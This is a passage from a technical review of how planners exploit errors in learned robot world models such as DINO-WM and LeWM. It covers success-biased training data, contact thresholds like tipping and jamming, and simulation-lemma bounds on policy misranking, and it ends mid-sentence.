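Wall has by far the steepest decline of the three tasks, and much of that decline comes from a fault in the data. DINO-WM learns from the agent's recorded coordinates as well as from camera images. In the released Wall data, one unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but one unit in the recorded coordinates. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal because the validation data contain the same contradiction.

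As a result, the model predicts that an action moves the agent only half as far as it really does. CEM's hacked plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

Tian and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the model on corrected coordinates and running the same planner again. Success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82, or to 0.85 when they read the coordinates from the images instead of taking them from the simulator. Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. On a set of 50 problems, success was 0.42 after the same fine-tuning with the original labels, compared with 0.84 with corrected ones.

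The Wall experiment clearly shows that a search can find and use an error that the usual accuracy check misses. It doesn't show that a typical model loses half of its solved problems, since most datasets presumably don't contain this mistake. With corrected labels, CEM lost only 3% to 5% of the problems it had solved. The losses on Cube and Reacher have no such simple cause. Reacher is a simulated arm-control task where LeWM's planner loses nearly as large a share as on Wall.

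The mistake also shows how real errors differ from the independent noise in the bounds. Larger actions lead to larger underestimates of the distance travelled, so the error has a consistent direction that CEM can follow from one round to the next.

### Wider searches and longer searches

A planner can search harder by trying more candidates per round or by running more rounds, and Tian and colleagues tested both. Tripling the number of candidates changed the success rate from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall, from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.76 on TwoRoom. The gain on Wall was not statistically significant. Doubling the number of rounds reduced success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.28. This fits the idea that repeated resampling is more harmful than a larger sample, though only one task shows it clearly.

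Extra search helps when the model ranks plans well. On PushT, most failures are search failures. When Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates on this task, the number of solved problems rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with Terver and colleagues' JEPA-WM.

On Metaworld, where scoring failures dominate, the larger search lowered the predicted cost of the chosen plan on 108 of 112 tasks with either model. It lowered the true cost on only 48 tasks with one model and 53 with the other. Successes went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, and the second change could easily be chance. So when the model ranks plans badly, a larger search doesn't always make results worse, but most of its effect is on the predicted cost, which is no longer a good guide to the outcome.

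If differences in error between candidates are the cause, shrinking those differences should help more than searching more candidates. Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches on PushT with LeWM, using equal compute. They trained three copies of the model with different random seeds and ranked candidates by the average of the three predicted costs, after putting the costs on a common scale and adding a penalty where the copies disagreed. Success under replanning was 89.6% with one copy, 89.3% with one copy and three times as many candidates, and 92.0% with three copies. Copies trained in the same way shared at least 72% of the relevant error, which limits how much averaging can help. If their errors were fully independent, averaging three copies would shrink them by a factor of √3.

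### Chen's matched study

The Wall experiment follows single searches. A robot that replans makes many searches in a row, and each one changes where the next begins, so it is hard to tell what effect a longer search at one point would have had. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) reports an experiment designed to isolate one decision.

The task was PushT, and the planner was a small network that repeatedly adjusts a plan using the gradient of the predicted cost. Chen replayed the first ten commands of an episode so every run reached the same situation with the same history. The next search got 4, 8 or 12 updates, and all later searches got 8. Chen tested eight scenes with two related versions of LeWM, for a total of 16 cases.

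The planner succeeded in 9 cases with 4 updates, in 8 cases with 8 updates and in 7 cases with 12 updates. The extra updates did not turn any failure into a success.

Both of the lost successes come from the same scene, one with each version of the model:

| Model version | Updates | Predicted cost of the chosen plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 19.7 | Success |
| Original | 8 or 12 | 10.3 | Failure |
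| Fine-tuned | 4 or 8 | 21.7 | Success |
| Fine-tuned | 12 | 7.5 | Failure |

In this scene, a plan with a much lower predicted cost led to a worse result, and everything up to that decision was identical. But the study is weak evidence that extra search is harmful in general. Nothing changed in the other seven scenes. The two changes in this scene went in the same direction, but even unrelated changes would do so half the time by chance, and these are related because they occurred in the same scene and the models share an encoder.

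The failures may not be cases of model exploitation either. Chen lists several other possible causes, including a distance between image features that doesn't match task success, and later decisions in the same episode. In one failed run, the block's angle was within tolerance but the combined position of block and pusher was not. Chen did not report the true cost of the plans, which would have helped distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong objective. The planner also performed poorly, solving 8 of 16 other scenes, while LePlanner, an existing learned planner, solved all 16 with the same model.

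### Is CEM robust to model error?

Some evidence suggests that CEM doesn't have this problem. In the PointMaze experiment where gradient descent produced a growing gap between predicted and true cost, Agrawal and colleagues found practically no gap with CEM, and they write that sampling appears more robust to model error.

The finding seems right for that task. Tian and colleagues ran CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze, and the planner solved all 50 problems and lost none of them by the end. But PointMaze is too easy to settle the question. Lu and colleagues left it out of their study because the model's choice was already close to the best available in most situations. The same planner with the same family of models loses half of the problems it solves on Wall.

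CEM may well be safer than gradient descent against some errors. It moves towards the average of 30 high-scoring candidates, so a narrow region of wrong predictions has little effect because only a few samples land in it. Gradient descent can reach the lowest predicted cost within such a region. CEM should lose this protection when an error covers a wide range of plans, as the Wall mistake does, because many of the 30 candidates then benefit from the error.

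### Would stopping early be enough?

If plans get worse after round 11, the planner could stop there. This works fairly well on Wall. When Tian and colleagues chose a stopping round on separate problems, success rose from 0.39 to 0.56. DINO-WM's released settings for Wall already stop each search after 10 rounds, and CEM reaches 0.88 with one chance to replan, so someone using those settings might never notice the fault.

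Early stopping gains much less on the other tasks. It raised the Cube score from 0.64 to 0.68 and left TwoRoom at 0.77. Even on Wall, its score of 0.56 is far below the corrected model's 0.82 and the 0.76 from Tian and colleagues' own remedy, which checks each plan's predicted states and runs for all 30 rounds.

No single stopping round works for every problem. On Wall, CEM had a working plan at some round for 122 of the 148 problems (82%), but never for more than 56% at the same round. Some problems need a long search, and by the time CEM finds plans for them, it has lost the working plans for others. Stopping at the right round for each problem could achieve 82%, but that would require identifying the working plan, which the predicted cost doesn't do.

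The right amount of search also varies between models and tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for a smaller search that would keep success within a set tolerance of the full 9,000 candidates, with replanning allowed. Some of their results:

| Model and task | Share of the full search | Success with the full search | Success with the smaller search |
|---|---|---|---|
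| LeWM, Cube | 13.3% | 71% | 74% |
| LeWM, PushT | 50% | 85% | 88% |
| LeWM, Reacher | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Fast-LeWM, PushT | 26.7% | 95% | 89% |
| INTACT, Reacher | 3.3% | 85% | 100% |

Fast-LeWM is a faster version of LeWM, and INTACT also learns to propose actions, so its search starts from a good guess. The most striking result is INTACT's on Reacher, where one round of search solved every problem and the full 30 rounds solved 85%. Li and colleagues did not compare predicted and true costs, so their study can't show whether model errors caused the drop. The differences of three points could be noise, and Fast-LeWM did worse with less search.

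The sufficient share ranged from 3.3% to 80% across pairs of model and task, and no single value would have suited them all. Finding it required running the small search and the full search on the same practice episodes and comparing the real outcomes.

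## Why a model trained on few failures predicts success

A search can only pick an overrated plan if the model overrates some plans to begin with. Robot data make one kind of overrating likely. They contain many successes and few failures, so a model can fit them closely and still predict success for a push that would tip the box. The argument has five steps:

1. Most of the actions in robot recordings succeed.
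2. Training rewards accurate predictions only for the recorded actions.
3. In any one situation, the recordings usually contain a single action, so a model can fit them without learning what another action would do.
4. For an action it has no data on, the model predicts something close to the usual outcome, which is success.
5. The planner tries many actions that nobody recorded and picks the one with the best prediction.

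Most of the systems described so far train and plan this way. The claims about what the recordings contain and how a network treats an unfamiliar action are empirical, and both have exceptions.

### Recordings of success

People who record robot demonstrations are trying to complete the task, and failed attempts waste time and sometimes break things. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond the Happy Path* that successful demonstrations dominate robot training data. If a gripper closes a centimetre off target, the object may tip, slide away or slip out of the fingers, but the recordings rarely show this.

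Missing failures can't explain every hacked plan. DINO-WM's training data for Wall were collected from random movement, so they had no bias towards success, and its hacked plans there came from wrong position labels.

### One action per situation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof that a model can fit such data while ignoring actions altogether. Each record consists of a situation x, the action a that the robot took, and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor f(x, a) estimates the outcome, and training penalises it for being wrong about y. Suppose the recorded action depends only on the situation, so that a = π(x) in every record. For any predictor f, one can then write down another:

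h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The predictor h ignores the proposed action and always returns f's answer for the recorded one. In the training data, the proposed action is the recorded one, so h and f give identical answers and have equal losses. Fitting the data therefore gives no reason to prefer f, which depends on the proposed action.

Suppose every recording of a mug shows the gripper closing on the handle and lifting. A model that predicts that the mug will rise whenever a mug is in the picture fits these recordings perfectly, but it would also predict that the mug rises when the gripper never closes.

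The proof shows only that a network could ignore actions. Xu and colleagues point out that a network shares its parameters across situations, so it may learn about an action in one situation from its use in a related one. Human operators also vary their movements, which violates the proof's assumption of one action per situation. The proof applies to failures as well as successes. If a team recorded many failures but only one action per situation, a model could still fit the data without learning the effects of other actions.

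### Do trained models ignore actions?

They seem to do so partly, and mostly where demonstrators always do the same thing. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe what a model learns if it stops using the action:

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

Here T is the true transition rule and π(a | s) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The sum averages the outcomes of the demonstrator's actions, so a model that has learned it predicts what usually happens next, whatever action the planner proposes.

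To test for this, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, fed the model a range of other actions, and measured how much its prediction changed. The predictions changed less in states where the demonstrator's behaviour was narrow. In PushT, for instance, the demonstrator nearly always heads for the block when far from it, and in Insert-Peg, a simulated insertion task, the arm carries the peg towards the target. A small change in the prediction isn't always a mistake, since some actions do make little difference.

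In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) call the extreme case an "action-marginalized" hallucination, in which the predicted video looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. They detect it by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error barely rises, the model wasn't using the actions. They attribute the problem to sparse coverage of states and actions in the training data.

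Xu and colleagues tested a released model for ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They edited action sequences from 40 recorded episodes in three ways: freezing the arms, reversing the order of the actions, and opening both grippers. The model's predicted task-success value changed by less than 0.01. Nobody executed the edited sequences, but opening both grippers would presumably have ruined at least some of the tasks.

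They also adapted a video model to a real robot arm using only successful demonstrations. The model predicted a success-like future for 65 of 71 executed attempts to move a cup, all of which had failed. The test counts a prediction as success-like if its image features are closer to those of a recorded success than to those of the recorded failure. Human raters were stricter. On a separate set of 15 failures, the test counted 13 predictions as successes and the raters counted 8, so even by the raters' count the model was wrong about half of the time.

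### A box that tips

Failures such as tipping begin at a threshold, and recordings from the safe side may contain no evidence that the threshold exists. An invented example shows how a planner can cross such a threshold.

A robot pushes a box across a table. The box is 6 cm wide, so its half-width b is 3 cm, and its coefficient of friction with the table, μ, is 0.5. The robot chooses the height h at which it pushes. Sliding the box takes a force of μW to overcome friction, where W is the weight of the box. Tipping it over its far bottom edge takes a force of W·b/h to overcome the turning effect of its weight. As the robot pushes harder, the box does whichever takes less force.

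| Push height | Force needed to slide | Force needed to tip | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.50 W | 1.50 W | Slides |
| 5 cm | 0.50 W | 0.60 W | Slides |
| 6 cm | 0.50 W | 0.50 W | Either |
| 9 cm | 0.50 W | 0.33 W | Tips |

The box therefore tips when h is greater than b/μ, which is 6 cm.

All the recorded pushes are at heights h between 2 and 5 cm. The box slides every time, and the distance it travels is 10 + 0.4h cm. A model fits this line exactly, so it has no error on the training data or on held-out pushes from the same range.

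Now the planner has to move the box 13.6 cm. The best push in the recorded range moves it 12 cm, which misses the target by 1.6 cm and has a predicted cost of 1.6² = 2.56. The model predicts that a push at 9 cm moves the box 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 13.6 cm, so its predicted cost is zero. The planner picks this push, and the box tips over.

Even a million more pushes between 2 and 5 cm would not help, because they would give the same line. As the height rises from 2 to 5 cm, the force needed to tip the box falls from 3 times to 1.2 times the force needed to slide it, but the recordings don't include forces, and the distances stay on the line. To avoid the mistake, a model would need information from elsewhere, such as recordings of other boxes tipping.

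Whether the plan fails also depends on the goal. If the target were 11.6 cm, the planner would push at 4 cm and the plan would work. A team that tested the planner only on distances like those in its recordings would never see it fail.

Recording some failures wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because many networks smooth over abrupt changes. When the box is pushed at a height of 6 cm, tiny differences in friction decide the result. Suppose half of these pushes move the box 12.4 cm and the other half tip it over without moving it along. A model that predicts a single distance and trains on squared error minimizes its error by predicting the average, 6.2 cm, even though no push produces that result.

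### Jamming and falling

Insertion has similar thresholds. When a robot puts a peg into a hole, a slight tilt makes the peg touch opposite sides of the hole, and friction at the two contacts can hold it there however hard the robot pushes. If the hole is 3 mm wider than the peg and the peg is about 5 cm deep, a tilt of around 3 degrees is enough. A model that predicts from camera images may be unable to detect this. *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026), which tests policies on a simulated peg-in-hole task, notes that the robot's view of the contact surfaces is severely blocked during insertion. Grasping is also sensitive to small changes around contact, which can decide whether the gripper nudges an object, lets it slip or keeps hold of it, according to *ContactGuard* (2026).

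A walking robot moves from one contact regime to another whenever a foot lands, lifts or starts to slip. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic World Model*, argue that a single network averages over these regimes, which makes planning unreliable at the boundaries between them. Their own model combines several smaller networks with a gate that weights them. They trained both designs in a simulator with soft contacts and tested them on four humanoid tasks in another simulator with stiff contacts. The success rate was 12% with the single network and 88% with their model. They attribute the failures to wrong predictions about slipping feet, but the success rates are indirect evidence for this. A plain mixture of networks reached only 24%, so splitting the model up doesn't by itself explain most of the gain.

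*Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) shows the effect of abruptness more cleanly, because it varied only the stiffness of the contacts in a simulator, meaning how sharply the force rises when objects touch. Even for a simple system, stiffer contacts made training much harder, and the resulting models needed more data and generalised worse. *ContactNets* (2020) reports that an ordinary deep network has difficulty with even a single object hitting a surface.

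Graph neural networks, which represent objects as connected points and learn how the points act on one another, do better. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites several studies in which they learned abrupt contact between rigid bodies, contrary to earlier claims that neural networks couldn't. *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) notes that such models can become more accurate than a hand-written physics simulator fitted to the same objects, even with fairly few real trajectories. So networks can learn sharp thresholds, at least when the data include examples from both sides.

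The difficulty remains even when the model receives exact positions instead of images. Nam and colleagues tested such models on new tasks that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. Planning worked as well as before or better on tasks that involved only free movement, but it always got worse on tasks that involved contact, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

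### No documented jam

There seems to be no published case of a robot jamming a part because its planner relied on a learned forward model. The closest ones each lack something:

- *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (2025) describes a robot that had to put an object into a holder. A video model predicted the result wrongly, a second model judged the action feasible on the basis of that prediction, and the real robot failed. This fits the pattern of a hacked plan, but nothing confirms that the object jammed.
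- *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (2020) reports that in a shape-insertion task the planner's model typically fails shortly after the part catches on the border of the hole. This puts the error where a jam would begin, but doesn't show that the search favoured plans that led there.
- Ding, Wang and Lu (2019), in *Transferable Force-Torque Dynamics Model for Peg-in-hole Task*, planned insertions with a learned model of forces instead of images. More than 80% succeeded. That counts somewhat against the worry, since a model that uses force readings has information a camera can't provide.

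Jamming is therefore a plausible example of forward-model hacking, but nobody has demonstrated it. The Insert-Peg result makes it more plausible, because the models' predictions depended less on the proposed action while the arm was carrying the peg to the target, when a small correction could prevent a jam.

### What a thousand successes prove

A team with 1,000 successful demonstrations and no failures might conclude that failure is very rare. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below that.

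But this failure rate applies only to the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrator's situations. It also assumes that the team kept its failed runs. If the team deleted them, the thousand successes put no bound on the failure rate.

Only recordings of similar actions help estimate how often the planner's actions fail. If 100 of the 1,000 demonstrations used a similar action, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. The limit is 26% with 10 such demonstrations and 100% with none. None of the recorded pushes on the box were above 5 cm, so the recordings were compatible with every push at 9 cm failing.

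Even if the failure rate really were at most 0.3%, that limit would offer less protection than it seems to. If 0.3% of a planner's candidates fail, a search through 9,000 candidates will include about 27 failures, and the search will favor them if the model scores them too highly.

### A model that predicted failures anyway

A model that has learned a task only from successes can still predict failures on it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*. Their model, Prophet, takes a first camera frame and a sequence of actions and generates a video of the result. They fine-tuned it on BRIDGE, a collection of real tabletop recordings, using only successful demonstrations. When they gave it poor action sequences, it generated realistic failures, in which the robot stopped short of the target or drifted away after contact.

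One possible reason is that, before the fine-tuning, Prophet had already learned from more than 31 million sampled trajectories from several robots and laboratories. In that data, the same movement had many different results, and some of the attempts may have failed. The box model lacked this kind of outside information.

The kind of failure also matters. To predict that an arm stops short, a model only has to draw the arm where the actions put it, which successful recordings teach well. To predict that a box tips, the model must have learned the point at which it tips. Zhang and colleagues also show missed grasps on LIBERO, but they had added runs by a trained policy to at least some of their fine-tuning data for that benchmark, and those runs may have included misses. Their evidence consists of selected videos, and they don't report how often Prophet predicts failure when the real robot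 fails.

Policies could still learn from Prophet. Three policies that practised in a version of Prophet adapted to a real robot arm then succeeded 25 to 30 percentage points more often on that robot. One of the four tasks was to grasp a smooth plastic bottle that slips out if the gripper is slightly tilted.

In the same experiments, the people who recorded the training demonstrations sometimes adjusted the object's position partway through a run, and Prophet sometimes predicts similar adjustments. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's fidelity. The predictions are faithful to the recordings, but nobody would adjust the object for a robot working alone.

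### When the data do contain failures

The official training data for the LIBERO model that Xu and colleagues studied contain 2,000 records, 300 of them failures. If a shortage of failures were the only problem, this model should do fairly well.

Xu and colleagues tested a learned world model on 484 failures, which they had produced by altering successful demonstrations and executing them in the simulator. The model predicted success for 79% of them, a share called its optimism. After they fine-tuned the model with the 300 recorded failures repeated more often, its optimism was still 78%.

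The model scores each action sequence, and a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success. The average was 0.603 for sequences that succeeded and 0.601 for altered versions that failed. The model gives both nearly the same score, as a predictor that ignores actions would, and its confidence in success is modest.

The 300 failures came from a policy's own runs, which generally don't show a success and a failure branching off from the same moment. That fits the proof, which depends on having one action per situation, not on the number of failures. The evidence isn't conclusive, because repeating old failures also adds no new situations. Xu and colleagues caution that policy failures may still be useful in general. Their attempt to repair the model with a different kind of failure is described later.

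### When the default is that nothing moves

A model with little data on an action does not necessarily predict that the action will succeed. Zhao and colleagues tested five large video models on simulated grasps. They made many of the grasps fail by shifting, rotating or mistiming the gripper. They then compared each model's error in predicting the object's motion with that of a trivial predictor that repeats the first frame. The best model's error was only 10% lower, and two models did worse than the trivial predictor. In one example, a remote control tilts during the grasp, but in the predicted video it barely moves.

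The effect on a planner depends on the goal. If the task is to move an object and the model predicts no motion, the plan scores poorly, and the planner may reject plans that would work. But many tasks also require something to stay where it is, such as a glass next to the target. A model that predicts no motion predicts success on that requirement, so a plan that knocks the glass over looks as good as one that avoids it.

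### More varied data and false motion

*Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026) tested whether broader data would be enough. In its simulated task, a pusher has to move one of three boxes to within 5 cm of a goal. The CEM planner ran a new search after every step, with three rounds of 256 candidates each. The experiment changed only the planner's model.

With the true simulator as its model, the planner solved every episode, usually in about 11 steps. The search was therefore good enough, and any failures with a learned model came from the model. Of the two learned models tested, the dense model is a single network that predicts the positions of all the boxes at once. The sparse model first predicts whether each box will move, then predicts a change only for the boxes it has marked as moving.

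| Model or controller | Success at first | After retraining on more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 1.00 | – |
| Hand-written controller | 0.95 | – |
| Random actions | 0.15 | – |
| Sparse model | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Dense model | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At first, both learned models did worse than random actions, for opposite reasons. The dense model predicted that boxes would move 5 to 10 cm when the pusher wasn't touching them, so a plan could appear to bring the box closer to the goal without making contact. The sparse model predicted no motion in the nearly still scenes the planner started from, so the planner had little basis for choosing between plans.

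Thakkar and colleagues then retrained the models on a mixture of scripted and random pushes, which covered the angles of approach that the planner tries. They also gave the sparse model new inputs that describe contact. Its success rate rose to 0.23, which is not significantly better than random. The dense model still predicted false motion and failed in every episode with all three random seeds.

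Part of the false motion may come from how Thakkar and colleagues selected their data. For their prediction experiments, they kept only steps in which something moved, so that still scenes would not dominate the scores. If the planning models learned mostly from such steps too, they saw few examples of a push that misses. The dense model's design may also contribute. It predicts each box's position from scratch rather than its change in position, so it has to reproduce the position of every stationary box exactly to avoid false motion. Thakkar and colleagues did not test a dense model that predicts changes. Both of their models have fewer than 100,000 parameters, so the result may not carry over to the large video models.

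## How accurate a model must be for planning to be safe

The box model had no error on pushes like those in its recordings, but one wrong prediction about a different kind of push was enough to tip the box. Reinforcement-learning theory can be used to work out how small a model's error must be, and where, for its ranking of plans to be reliable. These conditions are hard to meet for models trained mostly on successes.

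### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits the difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality. Model error here means total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and in reality. For example, if a push has a 15% chance of tipping a box and otherwise slides it, but the chance of tipping is 5% in the model, the distance is 0.10.

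Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Assume that the reward is known and lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and write h = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon, which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9. No policy can then be worth more than h. The original lemma is

|J_real − J_model| ≤ δ · h · (h − 1)

The horizon appears twice in the limit because an error can occur at any step and can affect all later rewards. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 at a horizon of 10. At a horizon of 1,000 it is 9,990, which is uninformative because it is about ten times the largest possible value.

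Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to overcounting. The usual proof adds new error at every step, even after the model and reality have completely parted. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the two still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. With δ = 0.01, that is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Adding up the reward that could be lost at each step gives

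|J_real − J_model| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The limit is now 0.83 at a horizon of 10 and 909 at a horizon of 1,000, and it never exceeds h.

The new bound is tight, meaning that some pairs of worlds reach it exactly. One example is the walker that can't get up after a fall, where δ is 0.5 and the value of always choosing action A differs between reality and the model by 8.2, the most the bound allows. So the worst case is an irreversible failure that happens in only one of the two worlds.

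The limit doubles for a planner, because the model may overrate the policy it ranks first by the full amount and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount.

In many robot tasks, only the final state matters. For a score between 0 and 1 that depends only on that state, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a simpler limit on the error in the predicted score. The error is at most the number of steps times δ, the error per step. If a plan takes five model steps and δ is 0.02, the predicted chance of success is off by at most 10 percentage points.

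### Why imperfect models misrank policies

A model can estimate every policy's value almost correctly and still reverse the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this is almost unavoidable. The theorem requires a set of policies that contains at least one policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. It also assumes that at least two policies differ in value in the model, and at least two differ in reality. Under these conditions, however accurate the model is, it either ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality or reverses at least one pair.

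The proof uses two functions, one giving each policy's value in reality and the other its value in the model. At each policy, the gradient of either function points in the direction in which that value increases fastest.

Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers: p, how often the robot pushes low in one situation, and q, how often it grips gently in another. In reality, value rises by 3 per unit of p and by 1 per unit of q. In the model, the rates are 1 and 3. The model correctly predicts that raising either number helps, but it gets their relative benefits wrong. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.01 increases value by 0.02 in reality and reduces it by 0.02 in the model, so the policies before and after this step are a reversed pair.

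A step like this exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions, including opposite ones. If they instead point the same way at every policy in the set, the rankings must agree. Value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that are aligned throughout a small region are aligned everywhere. The model's value is therefore constant along each contour of real value. Each contour is connected, so each real value corresponds to one model value, and higher real values correspond to higher model values.

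### Near-optimal policies and finite sets

Reversed pairs can include policies that a planner might choose. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that restricting the set to policies within 0.1 of the best value, or to policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state, doesn't remove the problem. The theorem needs only a little room to adjust the policies, and both restricted sets still allow it.

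The three-state model with uniform noise is an example. It ranked policies correctly when a single probability governed all three states. If each state has its own probability, the paper's transition probabilities yield reversed pairs right next to the optimum:

| Policy | Value lost in reality | Value lost in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the worse action 1% of the time in the first state | 0.041 | 0.022 |
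| Picks the worse action 5% of the time in the third state | 0.035 | 0.029 |

Reality favours the second policy and the model favours the first. The best policy is worth 5.7 in reality, so this reversal hardly matters.

CEM compares a finite list of plans, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On a finite list, an accurate enough model can be completely safe. If every two plans differ in true value by at least 1 and the horizon is 10, a δ below about 0.006 keeps each value within 0.5 of the truth, so the model ranks all the plans correctly. But the candidates in CEM's last rounds are nearly tied, and ranking them correctly would take a far more accurate model.

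Nobody has found a general condition for which tasks and finite sets of policies allow a model that is imperfect but safe. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any finite set of policies allows an imperfect reward that treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses their order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one more mild assumption. The same guarantee fails for models, though the counterexample is harmless. It has three policies, one of which earns the reward at every step and another never, wherever they end up. Every model ranks the three correctly, so no imperfect ranking is possible.

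### The safe horizon

The simulation lemma does give a guarantee under Bhamidipaty and colleagues' looser definition, which ignores reversals within a tolerance ε. For a larger reversal to occur, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. If the lemma keeps every error at or below ε, no such reversal exists. Setting the tight bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

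H = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

At any effective horizon up to H, the model never reverses the order of two policies by more than ε. If the tolerance ε is 1, which is the most a policy can earn in one step, the formula for H simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error δ of 0.01 then gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

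This slow growth depends partly on the fixed tolerance. A value of 1 is a large share of what a policy can earn over 11 steps but a small share over 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible value, the same bound gives a horizon of 1 + 0.11/δ:

| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
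| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

### What one missing failure does to the guarantee

The bottom row of the table applies to a model whose training data did not include a particular failure. δ is a maximum over all states and actions, so one bad prediction can determine it. Suppose a push at 9 cm always tips the box, but the model predicts with probability 1 that the box will slide. The real and predicted outcomes don't overlap, so δ is 1 even if the model predicts every other push perfectly, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is 2 steps. If the push tips the box only one time in ten and the model never predicts tipping, δ is at least 0.1 and the safe horizon is at most 4.2 steps.

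The usual test of a forward model, its average error on held-out recordings, therefore puts no limit on δ. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. A model with lower average error can even be worse for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWM on TwoRoom, and the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so the difference in planning may not be due to accuracy.

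Some versions of the lemma replace the maximum with an average. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives one that averages the model's error over the states and actions a policy visits. For a policy that never pushes above 5 cm, this average is zero. But the planner chooses the push at 9 cm, where the error is as large as it can be, and recordings without such pushes can't show that error.

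Janner and colleagues bound the gap between predicted and real value using the model's measurable error on the recorded data, plus a penalty for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. This penalty can be large even when the two policies are similar. If the model is perfect on its data, γ is 0.9, and the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's by up to 5%, the bound allows the real value to fall short of the predicted value by 20, although no policy can be worth more than 10.

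### How far to trust the worst case

The inevitability theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find one. The argument that planners do find such pairs rests on the optimizer's curse and on experiments such as Tian and colleagues' searches on Wall and Cube.

The safe horizon can also be far too cautious. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared its guarantee with the largest actual reversal for several models at γ = 0.9:

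| Worst-case error δ | Largest actual reversal | Reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with the largest error has a much smaller reversal than the one above it, so δ is a poor guide to the danger. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it covers only policies that use the same action probabilities in every state. Across all policies, the reversal in the first row is small but not zero.

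δ also counts errors that have no bearing on the task. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television playing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static can have a large total variation error and still give every policy exactly the right value. They propose training a model to minimise the largest gap in value that any policy can find. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

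Applying the theory to DINO-WM and LeWM raises a more basic problem, because they predict a single outcome instead of probabilities. If the predicted state differs even slightly from the real one, the two distributions don't overlap and the total variation error δ is 1. Such models are trained to minimize squared error, but Jiang notes that a small squared error doesn't guarantee a small total variation error. A small squared error can still be enough if the task is smooth, meaning that similar states have similar values.

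*On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for deterministic models. For a fixed plan and γ = 0.9, the bound requires that the distance between two nearby states never grow by more than about 11% per step. That may hold for an arm moving through free space, but it can't hold for a box at its tipping point, where a tiny difference in state determines whether the box slides or falls. The bound therefore doesn't apply at such thresholds, where many failures begin.

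Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only finite sets of states and actions, and they leave continuous and partly hidden states to future work. The states of a robot with a camera are both continuous and partly hidden. The worst case is still relevant to robots, because the walker that reaches the bound falls and stays down, as a tipped box does.

### Planning less far ahead

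If errors compound with the horizon, a planner might do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can improve results even when computation is free. A task has an evaluation horizon h_e, over which reward counts, but the planner can use a shorter horizon h. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the value lost is, with high probability,

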